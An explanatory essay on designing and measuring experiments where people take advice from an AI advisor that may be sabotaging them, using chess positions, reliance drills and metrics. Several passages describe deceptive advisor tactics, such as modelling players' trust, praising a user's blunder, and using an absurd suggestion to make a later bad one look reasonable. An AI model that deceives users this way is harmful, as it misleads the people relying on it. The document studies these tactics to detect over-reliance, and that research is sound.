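This would take a lot of chess, but it would show whether participants who accept a hostile advisor's bad moves are being deceived or just can't tell a strong player's moves from a weaker player's. A study of sabotage alone leaves that open. The reader wondered whether people would find it easier to tell an 1800-rated engine from a 2100-rated one than a 2700 from a 3300, and whether they might side with the worse advisor because it agrees with them more often.

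The same reader explained why a single recommendation usually reveals little about an advisor's strength. Ratings run from about 800 to 3500, or roughly ten steps of 300 points, and a difference of one step is enough to distinguish two players reasonably well from their games. If a game were the sum of 30 equally important moves, one move would distinguish the players less clearly by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, and the ten steps would shrink to fewer than two. In real games, a strong and a weak advisor hardly differ on most moves, but on a few pivotal ones the difference can be almost as clear as in a whole game. Researchers who use isolated positions should choose the pivotal ones so that participants have a difference to detect.

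### One advisor or several, scripted or live

If a participant has only one advisor and switches to the move it recommends, the advisor probably influenced the switch. With several advisors, the researcher has to separate each one's influence from that of the others and from the effect of seeing them agree. This is already nearly impossible with three advisors, as in the first game of Deception Chess.

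A study can use several advisors to test whether disagreement helps people find the truth. Miller and colleagues suggest giving the player unlabelled recommendations from both kinds of oracle, with more from the hostile side, or letting the two oracles debate while the player listens. Readers of Deception Chess objected that advisors debating a chess move can, given enough time, play out the disputed line in front of the player, which isn't possible for most real decisions. One reader proposed limiting each advisor to a recommendation and one answer to a question. Two saboteurs can also agree on the same losing move, and a participant who trusts the majority will then play it.

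The researcher must also choose between advice produced live during the session and recommendations scripted beforehand. A live advisor can answer questions and adapt its lies to the person, as the trivia-game saboteur of Musaffar and colleagues did by modelling players' trust. A script can't do this, but it gives every participant the same recommendation in the same position, and the researcher can check each one with an engine first. This check is worth making even when the advisor is a good player, because in the first game of Deception Chess, a warning that a deceiver had invented turned out to be correct.

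Scripted bad advice has to look natural. Keren mentions Maia, a project that trains chess engines to predict the moves of human players at a given level. A researcher could use it to find moves that lose material but that players of the participants' strength often choose. The good recommendations should be about as popular with such players as the bad ones. Otherwise participants could score well by rejecting anything that looks odd, and the study would measure their preference for familiar moves instead of their ability to judge advice.

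The bad move that the advisor recommends shouldn't be too tempting. If half the participants would play it anyway, they will already agree with the advice when it arrives, and researchers can't tell from their decisions whether they would have switched.

The interface can also affect how often people accept bad advice. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and this made them more likely to accept incorrect suggestions. In a chess study, accepting and rejecting a recommendation should therefore take the same amount of work.

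### Reliance drills

Researchers can also test reliance in the workplace. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose that organisations secretly put mistakes into an AI system's output and see whether employees catch them. They compare this to the fake scam emails that many companies send their own staff. Employees pass the drill if they reject the mistaken advice, and the organisation flags them as possibly over-reliant if they accept it.

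The investigators first decide what kind of mistake to plant. It must be bad enough that the employee would have done better alone, but not so obvious that anyone would notice. They can edit the AI's answers by hand or instruct the model to mislead. Hunter and colleagues instructed GPT-4o Mini, a small language model, to mislead on a medical exam question about a patient whose heart sounds indicated a hole between the upper chambers. The model typically answered correctly, but with this instruction it attributed the sounds to a narrowed valve and gave a short, plausible explanation.

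An unannounced drill during normal work best shows how people behave, but it can go wrong if a real emergency comes up. Doctors could have the right to suspend drills, and managers could schedule them outside busy periods. In some settings, such as nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment. After the drill, the investigators first give a simple warning to anyone who missed the mistake, then repair any harm and explain what happened.

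The main example is a doctor who sends patients emails drafted by an AI. About one draft in a thousand would contain a planted medical error, and the system would block the doctor from sending it. This drill is safe, but it yields very little data about any one doctor. A doctor who sends 50 emails a day for 240 days a year would see about 12 planted errors. A doctor who misses one error in five would still have about a 7% chance of catching all 12. The drill also can't detect under-reliance, because a doctor who distrusts the AI so much that they rewrite every email will pass.

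Hunter and colleagues outlined a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, a second would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two planted errors, with feedback after each. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the planted errors and feedback reduced over-reliance. They also suggested a fourth group that sees the planted errors but gets no feedback, to help separate the effect of the feedback from that of the errors.

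No trial of the complete drill seems to have followed. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* is probably the closest medical study. It measured whether clinicians in a simulated intensive care unit rejected unsafe recommendations from an AI tool, such as a large increase in a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure was already high. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, recommends deliberately wrong AI advice as a training exercise but does not test it.

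Airports have much more experience with planted errors. Many use software that projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage, and many countries require it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that these images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. A reliance drill could fail for the same reason. If the planted mistakes don't resemble the AI's own, employees may learn to recognise the drill without getting better at catching real mistakes.

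AI companies might be good candidates for drills, because their staff increasingly see the work of AI agents through other AI systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that people at Anthropic review about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that its automated monitors flag each week.

### Consent, debriefing and persuasive bad advice

A study of sabotage has to mislead people about something, but researchers can usually tell them so beforehand. Participants can agree to receive advice that may be deliberately bad without being told which advice it is. If this warning would spoil the experiment, the researcher needs a stronger justification and should explain the deception as soon as the session ends. Employees can't refuse as easily as volunteers and may worry about their jobs. An employer can announce that drills take place without saying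 when, roughly as with fire drills.

The debriefing should identify and correct every piece of bad advice. Correction matters less in chess than in medicine, where it is necessary because a student might otherwise remember the convincing explanation and forget that it was false. Hunter and colleagues also worry that people will reject good advice afterwards, or avoid the drills by using AI systems that their employer doesn't monitor. They recommend telling participants neither to trust AI advice blindly nor to reject all of it. Employees may also become anxious if they expect a trick at any moment, so the organisation should track morale.

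The bad advice itself can be dangerous. Miller and colleagues imagine an oracle that tries to get a player to design a bridge with a hidden, catastrophic flaw. Someone could use the plans to deceive real engineers, or an engineer could find them later and build the bridge. Miller and colleagues consider an oracle for designing biological agents far worse, because a hostile one would in effect search for weapons that look beneficial. They suggest that in some cases it might be best to erase the oracle's strategies before any human sees them.

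Chess is a good game to use because a losing move does no harm outside it, but the methods used to persuade people to play that move may be harmful elsewhere. A program that learns from hundreds of participants when people are most trusting, and which explanations they accept, has learned something that would be useful well beyond chess. Miller and colleagues note that play against humans would train the oracles to sabotage as well as to assist. A fixed script is safer because it doesn't learn from the people it deceives, though researchers should still consider whether to publish the most successful lies.

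### The layout of the invented study

The hypothetical study has 40 participants and uses isolated positions, one advisor and a script. In each of 40 positions, participants choose a move, see the advisor's recommendation and make a final choice. At two minutes per position, a session takes 80 minutes and the whole study takes about 53 hours of play, compared with the 1,540 hours that the comparison of win rates would need. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) used a similar layout, with sequences of 30 separate problems and an AI that was right 71% of the time in one version and 64% in another.

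The researcher tells participants that the advisor may be working against them, but doesn't say how likely this is or reveal any answers until the end. All the chess positions are close to even, so participants have no special reason to follow or ignore the advisor blindly. Each position has one best move, which the advisor recommends when giving good advice, and one tempting mistake, which it recommends when giving bad advice. The mistake usually weakens the participant's position modestly, but occasionally loses a queen.

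Each participant receives good advice in 20 positions and bad advice in the other 20, because an even split gives the researcher as much information as possible about both kinds. A real saboteur would give bad advice far less often, but if only one recommendation in ten were bad, each participant would see just four bad ones.

The researcher divides the positions into two sets and the participants into two random groups:

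| | Positions in set 1 | Positions in set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 participants | Good advice | Bad advice |
| Other 20 participants | Bad advice | Good advice |

Every position then appears 20 times with good advice and 20 times with bad, so the positions with bad advice are no harder on average than the rest. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used a simpler design, with errors always in the second, fourth and fifth of five writing tasks. This makes it difficult to tell whether people did badly because of the error or because the task was hard.

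"Bad" refers to the recommended move, so bad advice can still help a participant whose own first choice was even worse. In some positions, participants will also have already chosen the advised move. Participants A, B and C, described earlier, disagreed with the advisor in only 20 of their 40 positions.

The computer shuffles the 40 positions separately for each participant. This prevents any one order from affecting everybody, but some participants will still get a misleading start. The chance that the first three recommendations are all good is

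(20/40) × (19/39) × (18/38) ≈ 0.115

and the chance that they are all bad is the same. About nine of the 40 participants will therefore begin with the kind of run that Beck and colleagues created on purpose. The researcher should save the order that each person saw, so that the analysis can take it into account.

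## Recording the choice before and after the advice

The most direct way to find out what a participant would have done without advice is to ask for a decision first, as the hypothetical study does. The computer locks in this initial choice before showing the advisor's recommendation. The participant then makes a final choice, which may be the same as the first.

Miller and colleagues propose a stricter version for their chess oracles, in which players who have seen the advice may only keep their original move or switch to one that the oracle proposed. Every final choice then shows whether the player took the advice. Without this rule, some players will play a third move, and advice can change that decision even when the player rejects it. For example, a player might see why a recommended capture fails, realise that their own move fails for the same reason, and find a better one.

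A drawback of the rule is that participants must play one of two moves even when they have just worked out that both are bad. A researcher who mainly wants to know how much harm an advisor does should allow third moves and count them separately. The hypothetical study forbids them, which keeps the counting simple.

Payment also affects the first choice. If only the final choice earns money, participants have little reason to think about the first one, and someone who enters any legal move and waits for the advice will seem to change their mind constantly. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson paid for correct answers at both stages. They acknowledge that this may have encouraged hedging, since giving two different answers improves the chance of earning something. One remedy is to pay for only one of the two choices, picked at random afterwards, so that participants do best by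 giving their best answer both times.

### Agreement and switching

The agreement rate is the share of final choices that match the advice:

agreement rate = final choices that match the advice / all decisions

Researchers can calculate the rate of agreement with the advice even if they didn't record an initial choice, so the measure works on almost any record of what people did. But it counts coincidental agreement as reliance. A strong player will agree with a friendly oracle in many positions without needing its advice, and more often if the positions are easy.

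The switch fraction covers only the cases where the advice had something to change:

switch fraction = cases where the participant switched to the advice / cases where the initial choice and the advice differed

Recording both choices identifies participants who had already picked the advised move before seeing the advice. But some of those who switch to it afterward would have done so just from looking at the position again, particularly when the move is a tempting mistake. A chess researcher can measure how often this happens by including a few positions in which participants get a second look but no advice. If 5% of participants switch to the mistake without advice and 57% do so when the advisor recommends it, the second look explains very little of the switching.

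As participants A, B and C illustrated, neither measure shows whether the participant was right to follow the advice.

### Weight of advice

Numerical answers allow a finer measure, because a participant can move part of the way:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a participant gives White a 50% chance of winning, the advisor says 80%, and the participant changes the estimate to 65%. The weight is 15/30, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. A negative weight means they moved away from it. This is usually noise when the advisor is honest, but it may be deliberate when the participant suspects the advisor of lying.

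When the advice equals the initial answer, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. When the two are close, the weight can be extreme, which is almost as much of a problem. Bo and colleagues asked people to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. In their example, someone goes from 600 to 4,480 after a language model suggests 544, which gives a weight of 3,880 / −56, or −69.3. One such answer would outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones, so they dropped weights above 5 or below −5. Researchers should set a rule like this before seeing the data.

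An average weight can also mislead. If half the participants ignore the advice and half adopt it completely, the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone had moved halfway towards the advice. In most of the groups that Bo and colleagues studied, the weights clustered towards the two ends. To classify each case as "relied" or "did not rely", the researchers had to choose a cutoff, and the results depended heavily on it. People were counted as relying on the advice in 79.7% of cases if any real movement towards it was enough, in 60.7% if they had to move more than halfway, and in 32.7% if they had to adopt it almost completely. It is safer to show the whole distribution.

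Weight of advice doesn't apply to chess moves, because there is nothing halfway between moving a knight and moving a queen. A researcher can still ask participants to estimate the winning chances alongside each move, which would show when advice lowers their confidence without changing the move.

### Whether the participant was right to switch

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that take into account who was right. Relative AI reliance is how often participants who start out wrong accept correct advice:

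relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where the participant was wrong and the advice was right

Relative self-reliance is how often participants who start out right resist incorrect advice:

relative self-reliance = correct choices kept / cases where the participant was right and the advice was wrong

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. Like the switch fraction, they leave out cases where the initial choice and the advice agree.

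In the hypothetical study, "right" means the best move according to the engine. The table shows the 40 positions of a fourth participant, D:

| Initial choice and advice | Positions | What D did | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same move, right | 10 | Kept it | 10 | 10 |
| Same move, wrong | 2 | Kept it | 0 | 0 |
| D wrong, advice right | 10 | Switched in 7 | 0 | 7 |
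| D right, advice wrong | 10 | Switched in 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Both wrong, different moves | 8 | Switched in 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | Switched in 16 | 20 | 23 |

The four measures for D are:

- agreement rate = (12 + 16) / 40 = 70%
- switch fraction = 16 / 28 = 57%
- relative AI reliance = 7 / 10 = 0.70
- relative self-reliance = 6 / 10 = 0.60

The agreement rate is high partly because D had already chosen the advised move in 12 positions. D's score rises from 20 to 23, so the advisor seems to have helped, but D also abandoned four of ten sound choices. Always picking the better of the two moves would have given D a score of 30. The gains came from good advice, which a saboteur can stop giving at any time, and D would still be willing to give up a sound move for a bad one.

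The two ratios need to appear together, because a participant who ignores every recommendation has a relative self-reliance of 1, and one who accepts every recommendation has a relative AI reliance of 1. The number of decisions behind each ratio depends on how often the participant is wrong. A strong player might be wrong in only two positions where the advice is good, so their relative AI reliance could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Even D's ratios are each based on ten decisions, all by the same person.

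Researchers also use the word "over-reliance" for several different fractions. D's result depends heavily on which one they choose:

| What counts as over-reliance | D's result |
|---|---|
| Right moves abandoned for wrong advice, out of all disagreements | 4 / 28 = 14% |
| Right moves abandoned for wrong advice, out of cases where D was right and the advice wrong | 4 / 10 = 40% |
| Wrong advice adopted, out of all disagreements in which the advice was wrong | 9 / 18 = 50% |
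| Final choices that match wrong advice, out of all wrong advice | 11 / 20 = 55% |

Raees and Papangelis give the first of these as the formula for over-reliance. The second is 1 minus relative self-reliance. The last can be calculated without an initial choice, but it includes two mistakes that D had made before the advisor recommended them. A reader who compares over-reliance across studies without checking the denominator could easily mistake a difference in the formula for a difference in behaviour.

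### The positions that the usual scheme leaves out

The scheme of Schemmer and colleagues has four outcomes: the participant rightly or wrongly switches, or rightly or wrongly stays. It does not cover the eight positions in which D and the advisor chose different wrong moves. This made no difference in their own experiment, where participants judged whether a hotel review was genuine or fake, because there was only one wrong answer to each question. With about 30 legal moves, a player and an advisor can easily be wrong in different ways.

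Bo and colleagues had this problem with five-option multiple-choice questions. They counted switching from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance, because it doesn't improve the answer and the person would learn more by working on the problem. By this rule, D resisted bad advice in 9 of 18 positions, so relative self-reliance falls from 0.60 to 0.50.

For each of the eight chess positions, the researcher can compare centipawn losses to see whether the advice was better or worse than D's own choice. Bo and colleagues treated the jar estimates similarly, so a suggestion that was far too low still counted as good advice for someone whose own estimate was even lower.

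The eight positions also help to show whether D can tell good advice from bad. D adopted 70% of the good advice when wrong and 40% of the bad advice when right, but this gap could arise without any such ability if D felt less sure in the positions where D was wrong and switched whenever unsure, without weighing the recommendation. The researcher can check this by comparing only positions where D's first choice was wrong. There, D adopted good advice in 7 of 10 cases (70%) and bad advice in 5 of 8 (63%), so there is hardly any sign that D could tell the difference.

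These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion about one person, but the same comparison across all 40 participants would be informative. People who switch whenever they feel unsure do well with an honest advisor that knows more than they do, but a saboteur can mislead them by waiting for a position they find difficult.

### What experiments have found

The same caution applies to published results. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge 16 hotel reviews each, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI judged half of them correctly. For one group, the AI also highlighted the words that had most influenced its verdict.

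Without the highlighting, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. This means that people whose first answer was wrong adopted right advice 30% of the time, and people whose first answer was right adopted wrong advice 28% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%. Because the two rates are so close, I think people mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI told them. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

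With the highlighting, people adopted right advice 39% of the time and wrong advice 31% of the time, and accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3%. This pattern is more encouraging, but the increase in relative AI reliance was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). The task also had only two possible answers, so the researchers couldn't tell whether people were judging the advice or just switching when they felt unsure.

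Explanations don't always help people judge advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance, meaning people accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect advice. A single combined score can hide this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, so the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell the two apart.

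Bo and colleagues tested three ways of making people more careful with a language model. The 400 participants each answered two difficult questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, and estimated the contents of two jars. A control group received ordinary advice from GPT-4o. A second group received the same advice with a reminder to verify it, a third saw highlights on the words the model was least certain about, and a fourth received reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it.

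Besides the two ratios, the researchers calculated how many times more often people adopted good advice than bad:

appropriate reliance ratio = relative AI reliance / (1 − relative self-reliance)

A value of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. The LSAT results were:

| Group | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
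| Reminder to verify | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 |
| Answer not stated | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 |

People in the last two groups resisted more of the bad advice, but they also seem to have accepted less of the good advice, though that difference was not statistically significant. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect a general reluctance to follow the model. Withholding the answer also took much more of participants' time.

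Only the reminder significantly improved the appropriate reliance ratio, and the evidence for it is weak. Of the twelve comparisons with the control group, counting the jar task at three cutoffs, only the reminder's effect on the LSAT questions had a p-value below 0.05 (it was 0.04). One such result in twelve would not be surprising if none of the methods worked. The ratio can also be high for people who ignore almost all advice. Someone who adopts 2% of good advice and 1% of bad advice scores 2.0, while D, counted in the same way, scores 0.70 / 0.50, or 1.4.

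Participants were also poor judges of their own decisions. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right decision about it.

Research with these measures is still young. Raees and Papangelis narrowed 729 search results down to 22 experiments, of which ten reported relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. Thirteen reported some form of over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance, so a method that only makes people distrust AI could look like a success in many of the experiments. Almost all participants were laypeople, mostly recruited online, and many did tasks unrelated to what they knew. Raees and Papangelis also found that few studies track how reliance develops over repeated use, which is when a patient saboteur would build up trust.

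### Whether choosing first changes the result

The main objection to asking for an initial choice is that it changes the behaviour being measured. People who must commit to an answer first think harder about the problem, and then have that answer to defend. Bo and colleagues accept that answering first may be a form of "cognitive forcing", a design that makes people think before they accept advice. They expect many people to skip this step and rely on language models by default. If so, such experiments understate how much people rely on AI in everyday life.

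Showing the advice together with the question also has a bias. Bo and colleagues argue that it gives paid volunteers little reason to engage with the problem, so over-reliance may be artificially high. They didn't test this, but it is plausible. The better design depends on the setting the researcher wants to imitate. Recording a choice first suits a study of radiologists who read a scan before turning on the software, while showing the advice immediately suits a study of students who paste questions straight into a chatbot.

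Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used the sequential design, in which people decide, see the advice and decide again. Four used a concurrent design, in which people see the advice from the start (some experiments used both). A concurrent design doesn't record initial choices, so the researcher has to use a separate group that gets no advice to estimate what people would have chosen without it.

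Suppose 20 people see a position without advice and 4 of them choose the tempting mistake. Another 20 see it with a recommendation to play the mistake, and 12 choose it. Let *u* be the share who choose the mistake without advice and *v* the share who choose it with advice. The share of people whom the advisor persuaded, among those who would otherwise have played something else, is

(*v* − *u*) / (1 − *u*) = (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 50%

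This is the concurrent design's nearest equivalent to the switch fraction. It assumes that nobody avoids a move because the advisor recommended it, which is doubtful when participants suspect sabotage. If some people do, the simple formula gives only a minimum for the share the advisor persuaded. For example, if suspicion deters half of the 20% who would have played the mistake on their own, only 10% of the group would still have played it without being persuaded. The advisor must then have persuaded (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 63%, of the 80% who would not have played it on their own.

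Like other comparisons between groups, this one can't show which people the advisor persuaded. The researcher couldn't fill in D's table or find out whether a few participants did most of the switching. For a study of whether individuals can tell good advice from bad, the benefits of the sequential design usually outweigh its drawbacks.

A researcher can measure how much choosing first changes people's reliance on the advice by running both designs, with and without an initial choice, on the same positions. If 60% of people choose the mistake when they see the advice at once, but only 45% do so after making an initial choice, choosing first has protected some of them. The researcher should then present the switch fraction as describing people who have already thought about the position.

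Initial choices can also become less independent of the advice as a session goes on. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. In one condition, the AI had learned from data with too many dengue cases. After registering their study plan, the researchers noticed that repeated advice could influence people's answers before they saw the AI's next diagnosis. They added case order to their analysis to separate this gradual influence from the immediate effect of each piece of advice.

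The same thing could happen in chess. If a saboteur keeps recommending reckless pawn attacks, participants may begin to choose them unprompted. Their initial choices would then match the advice more often, and the switch fraction would exclude these matches even though the advisor's influence has grown. Because the hypothetical study shuffles the positions, the researcher can check whether participants initially pick the bad move more often when a position comes late in the session. A group without an advisor would show how much of any change is due to practice or tiredness.

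### When the advice is a conversation

All these measures assume that the advisor makes only one recommendation, but in a conversation it may make several. Suppose a participant first chooses a knight move and the advisor recommends a queen move. The participant objects, the advisor suggests a bishop move, and the participant plays it. The participant rejected the first recommendation and followed the second, so the researcher has to decide beforehand which one counts. The last recommendation before the final choice is probably the best default, but the researcher should keep a record of the others, because a saboteur might open with an absurd suggestion to make the next one look reasonable.

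Advice does not always include a recommendation. A warning such as "watch your back rank" can lead a player to change a move without naming another, so agreement and switching have no clear meaning. Bo and colleagues' study includes a mild example, a group that received reasoning without an answer. In the jar task, this group's weights of advice were more spread out than the other groups', and some fell below 0 or above 1, perhaps because people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves.

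Outside chess, the participant may also adopt only part of the advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that most existing measures come from tasks with a fixed right answer and a choice between accepting and rejecting the advice. Someone who asks a language model to improve a report might keep two of the model's paragraphs, rewrite a third and delete the rest. A researcher could look at each claim or edit separately, but would need a way to decide which ones were improvements.

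In a conversation, the advisor may also learn the participant's initial choice, and a saboteur can then do harm just by agreeing with it. If the participant is about to blunder, the saboteur only needs to praise the move. The initial choice, the advice and the final choice are then all the same, so the switch fraction and both relative measures exclude the case. The agreement rate includes it but can't distinguish it from harmless agreement.

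To detect this kind of sabotage, the researcher can have another group reconsider the same positions without advice. If 30% of people abandon a blunder without advice, but only 10% do so after the advisor has praised it, the praise has prevented about two-thirds of the corrections. Participants would have to be free to play any move, because under Miller and colleagues' rule, a player whose advisor agrees with them has no other move to choose.

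The researcher can also ask for the participant's preferred move after each message. This would show which message changed it, but each request makes the participant commit a little to a move and gives them another chance to think. As a compromise, the researcher could ask only some participants, chosen at random, and check whether their final choices differ from everyone else's. A study could also let the advisor answer questions freely but fix the move it recommends. The researcher would then know the advice in each position, but the conversations would still differ, and a saboteur could not change its recommendation when the participant began to doubt it.

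## Recording whether people consult, check and hand over decisions

Comparing a participant's choices before and after the advice shows whether they switched, but not how they decided to. One participant may switch as soon as the recommendation appears, while another first works out how the opponent would reply. Both could have the same switch fraction, but a saboteur would fool the first much more easily. To tell them apart, a researcher has to record whether participants ask for advice, how they check it, how much say they give the advisor, and how they manage once it is gone.

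### Asking for advice

In the hypothetical study, the advice appears automatically. If participants had to click a button to see it, the researcher could also calculate a consultation rate:

consultation rate = decisions in which the participant asks for advice / decisions in which advice is available

Someone who asks for advice in 30 of the 40 positions has a consultation rate of 75%. The rate is easy to record, and choosing when to ask resembles everyday chatbot use. But people can ask for advice without relying on it. A suspicious player may ask only to find out which move the advisor recommends, and then avoid it. A low rate could mean that participants distrust the advisor, find the positions easy or can't be bothered to click. The researcher can test the last explanation by randomly adding a short wait before some recommendations. If a five-second wait cuts the rate from 75% to 40%,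 participants made many of the requests more because asking was convenient than because they needed help.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured both how often people consulted an AI and what they did with its answers. They ran three preregistered experiments, meaning that they registered their hypotheses and plans beforehand. In all, 1,372 people took part, including a small online group that repeated the first experiment. Each person answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. (The best-known question of this kind says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.)

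People could choose whether to consult a GPT-4o chatbot shown beside the questions. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, run in a university laboratory, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those with access opened it on 54.4% of the questions where it was set to be right and 52.8% of those where it was set to be wrong. These rates should be about equal, since nobody could know what the chatbot would say before opening it. After opening it, people followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right, while those with access got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not.

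The figure of 80% probably overstates how often the chatbot changed people's minds, because many of them would have given the tempting answer anyway. People working alone got 54.2% of the questions wrong. Shaw and Nave did not collect an initial answer, but the formula for concurrent designs gives a rough estimate of the chatbot's influence. Suppose that all the errors people made alone were the tempting answer, and that those who opened the chatbot would otherwise have done as well as the group without it. Among people who would have answered differently, the share who adopted the chatbot's wrong answer is then

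(0.798 − 0.542) / (1 − 0.542) ≈ 56%

The same calculation for right answers gives (0.927 − 0.458) / (1 − 0.458), or about 87%. On these assumptions, people were better at telling good advice from bad than the raw figures suggest, though more than half still accepted a wrong answer they would not have given on their own. The second assumption is doubtful, since people who choose to ask are probably less sure of the answer than people who don't.

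The other two experiments changed the conditions under which people answered. These are the rates at which people followed the chatbot once they had opened it:

| Condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Experiment 3, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
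| Experiment 3, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

In the second experiment, with 485 people, the time limit cut accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. People under the time limit opened the chatbot slightly less often (49.9% of the time, compared with 53.9%) and followed fewer of its right answers. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit made people less selective (p = 0.10). They counted unanswered questions as wrong, so some people who seem to have rejected a right answer may have run out of time.

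Participants in this experiment consulted the chatbot on 52% of questions on average, but few individuals consulted it at close to that rate. Each had the chatbot for six questions, and 170 of the 485 opened it once or never. On average, the other 315 must therefore have opened it for 71% to 80% of their questions. Whether the chatbot was right made little difference to the accuracy of people who rarely consulted it. Without a time limit, the more frequent users answered 80.0% of questions correctly when it was accurate and 20.4% when it was not. Researchers should report how consultation varies from person to person, because the average alone would suggest that everyone had moderate exposure to the bad advice, when about a third had almost none.

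In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each question they answered correctly, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This raised the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed more of its right answers, so they had not simply become more suspicious of everything it said.

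The bonus and feedback also raised accuracy when people answered without the chatbot, from 42.4% to 64.2%. Many people may therefore have rejected the chatbot's wrong answers because they had already worked out the right ones, so this improvement doesn't show that they were checking it more carefully. Shaw and Nave introduced the bonus and feedback together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. People who received both still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers.

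Across the experiments, when people opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time, overrode it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and overrode it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave call adopting these wrong answers "cognitive surrender", meaning that people accept an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. However, they classify people only by the answer they gave, so someone who studied the chatbot's explanation for a minute and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, just like someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to record how people check the chatbot's answers.

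### Checking the advice

The simplest measure of checking is the time between seeing the advice and making the final choice, but it is also the hardest to interpret. A strong player may see at a glance that a recommendation is sound, and a long pause may mean that the participant is checking the move, is confused by it or has stopped paying attention. Comparing each pause with the same person's usual time in similar positions helps, but the researcher learns more from knowing what the participant looked at.

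Researchers on industrial automation developed a way to record what people check. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, asked 56 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, participants had to diagnose the fault and order a repair. For 42 of them, an automated aid suggested a diagnosis. The screen hid each of the system's readings until the participant clicked on it, then showed it for ten seconds, so the computer recorded every reading a participant opened.

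The researchers worked out beforehand which readings anyone would need to check each diagnosis. They then calculated three measures:

- verification time: the time from the alarm to the first repair order
- relevant evidence opened: the share of all useful readings that the participant opened
- necessary evidence opened: the share of the readings needed to confirm the diagnosis beyond doubt that the participant opened, along with any tests on the system that the hardest faults required

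Manzey and colleagues credit this approach to an experiment their group published in 2008. In that experiment and a similar one from the same year, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who accepted it had not checked it properly.

The 2012 experiment complicates this picture. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. The researchers had told participants that the aid was imperfect and to check its diagnoses, but 18 of the 42 accepted the wrong diagnosis. (Of the 14 people working without an aid, only one failed to identify the same fault.) Seven of the 18 had skipped some of the necessary evidence. The other 11 had opened all of it, including the readings that contradicted the aid.

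Participants who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than before, while those who missed it carried on at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some people look at the evidence without taking it in, while others notice the contradiction and side with the aid. A log of clicks can't distinguish these cases, but a researcher could ask participants straight afterwards what a particular reading had been. Someone who remembers it correctly probably saw the contradiction and discounted it.

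People can check less without becoming careless. Over the three periods with the aid, participants opened fewer of the relevant readings but still opened about 93.5% of the necessary ones, possibly because they had learned which readings mattered. A researcher who counted only total clicks would have mistaken this for growing reliance.

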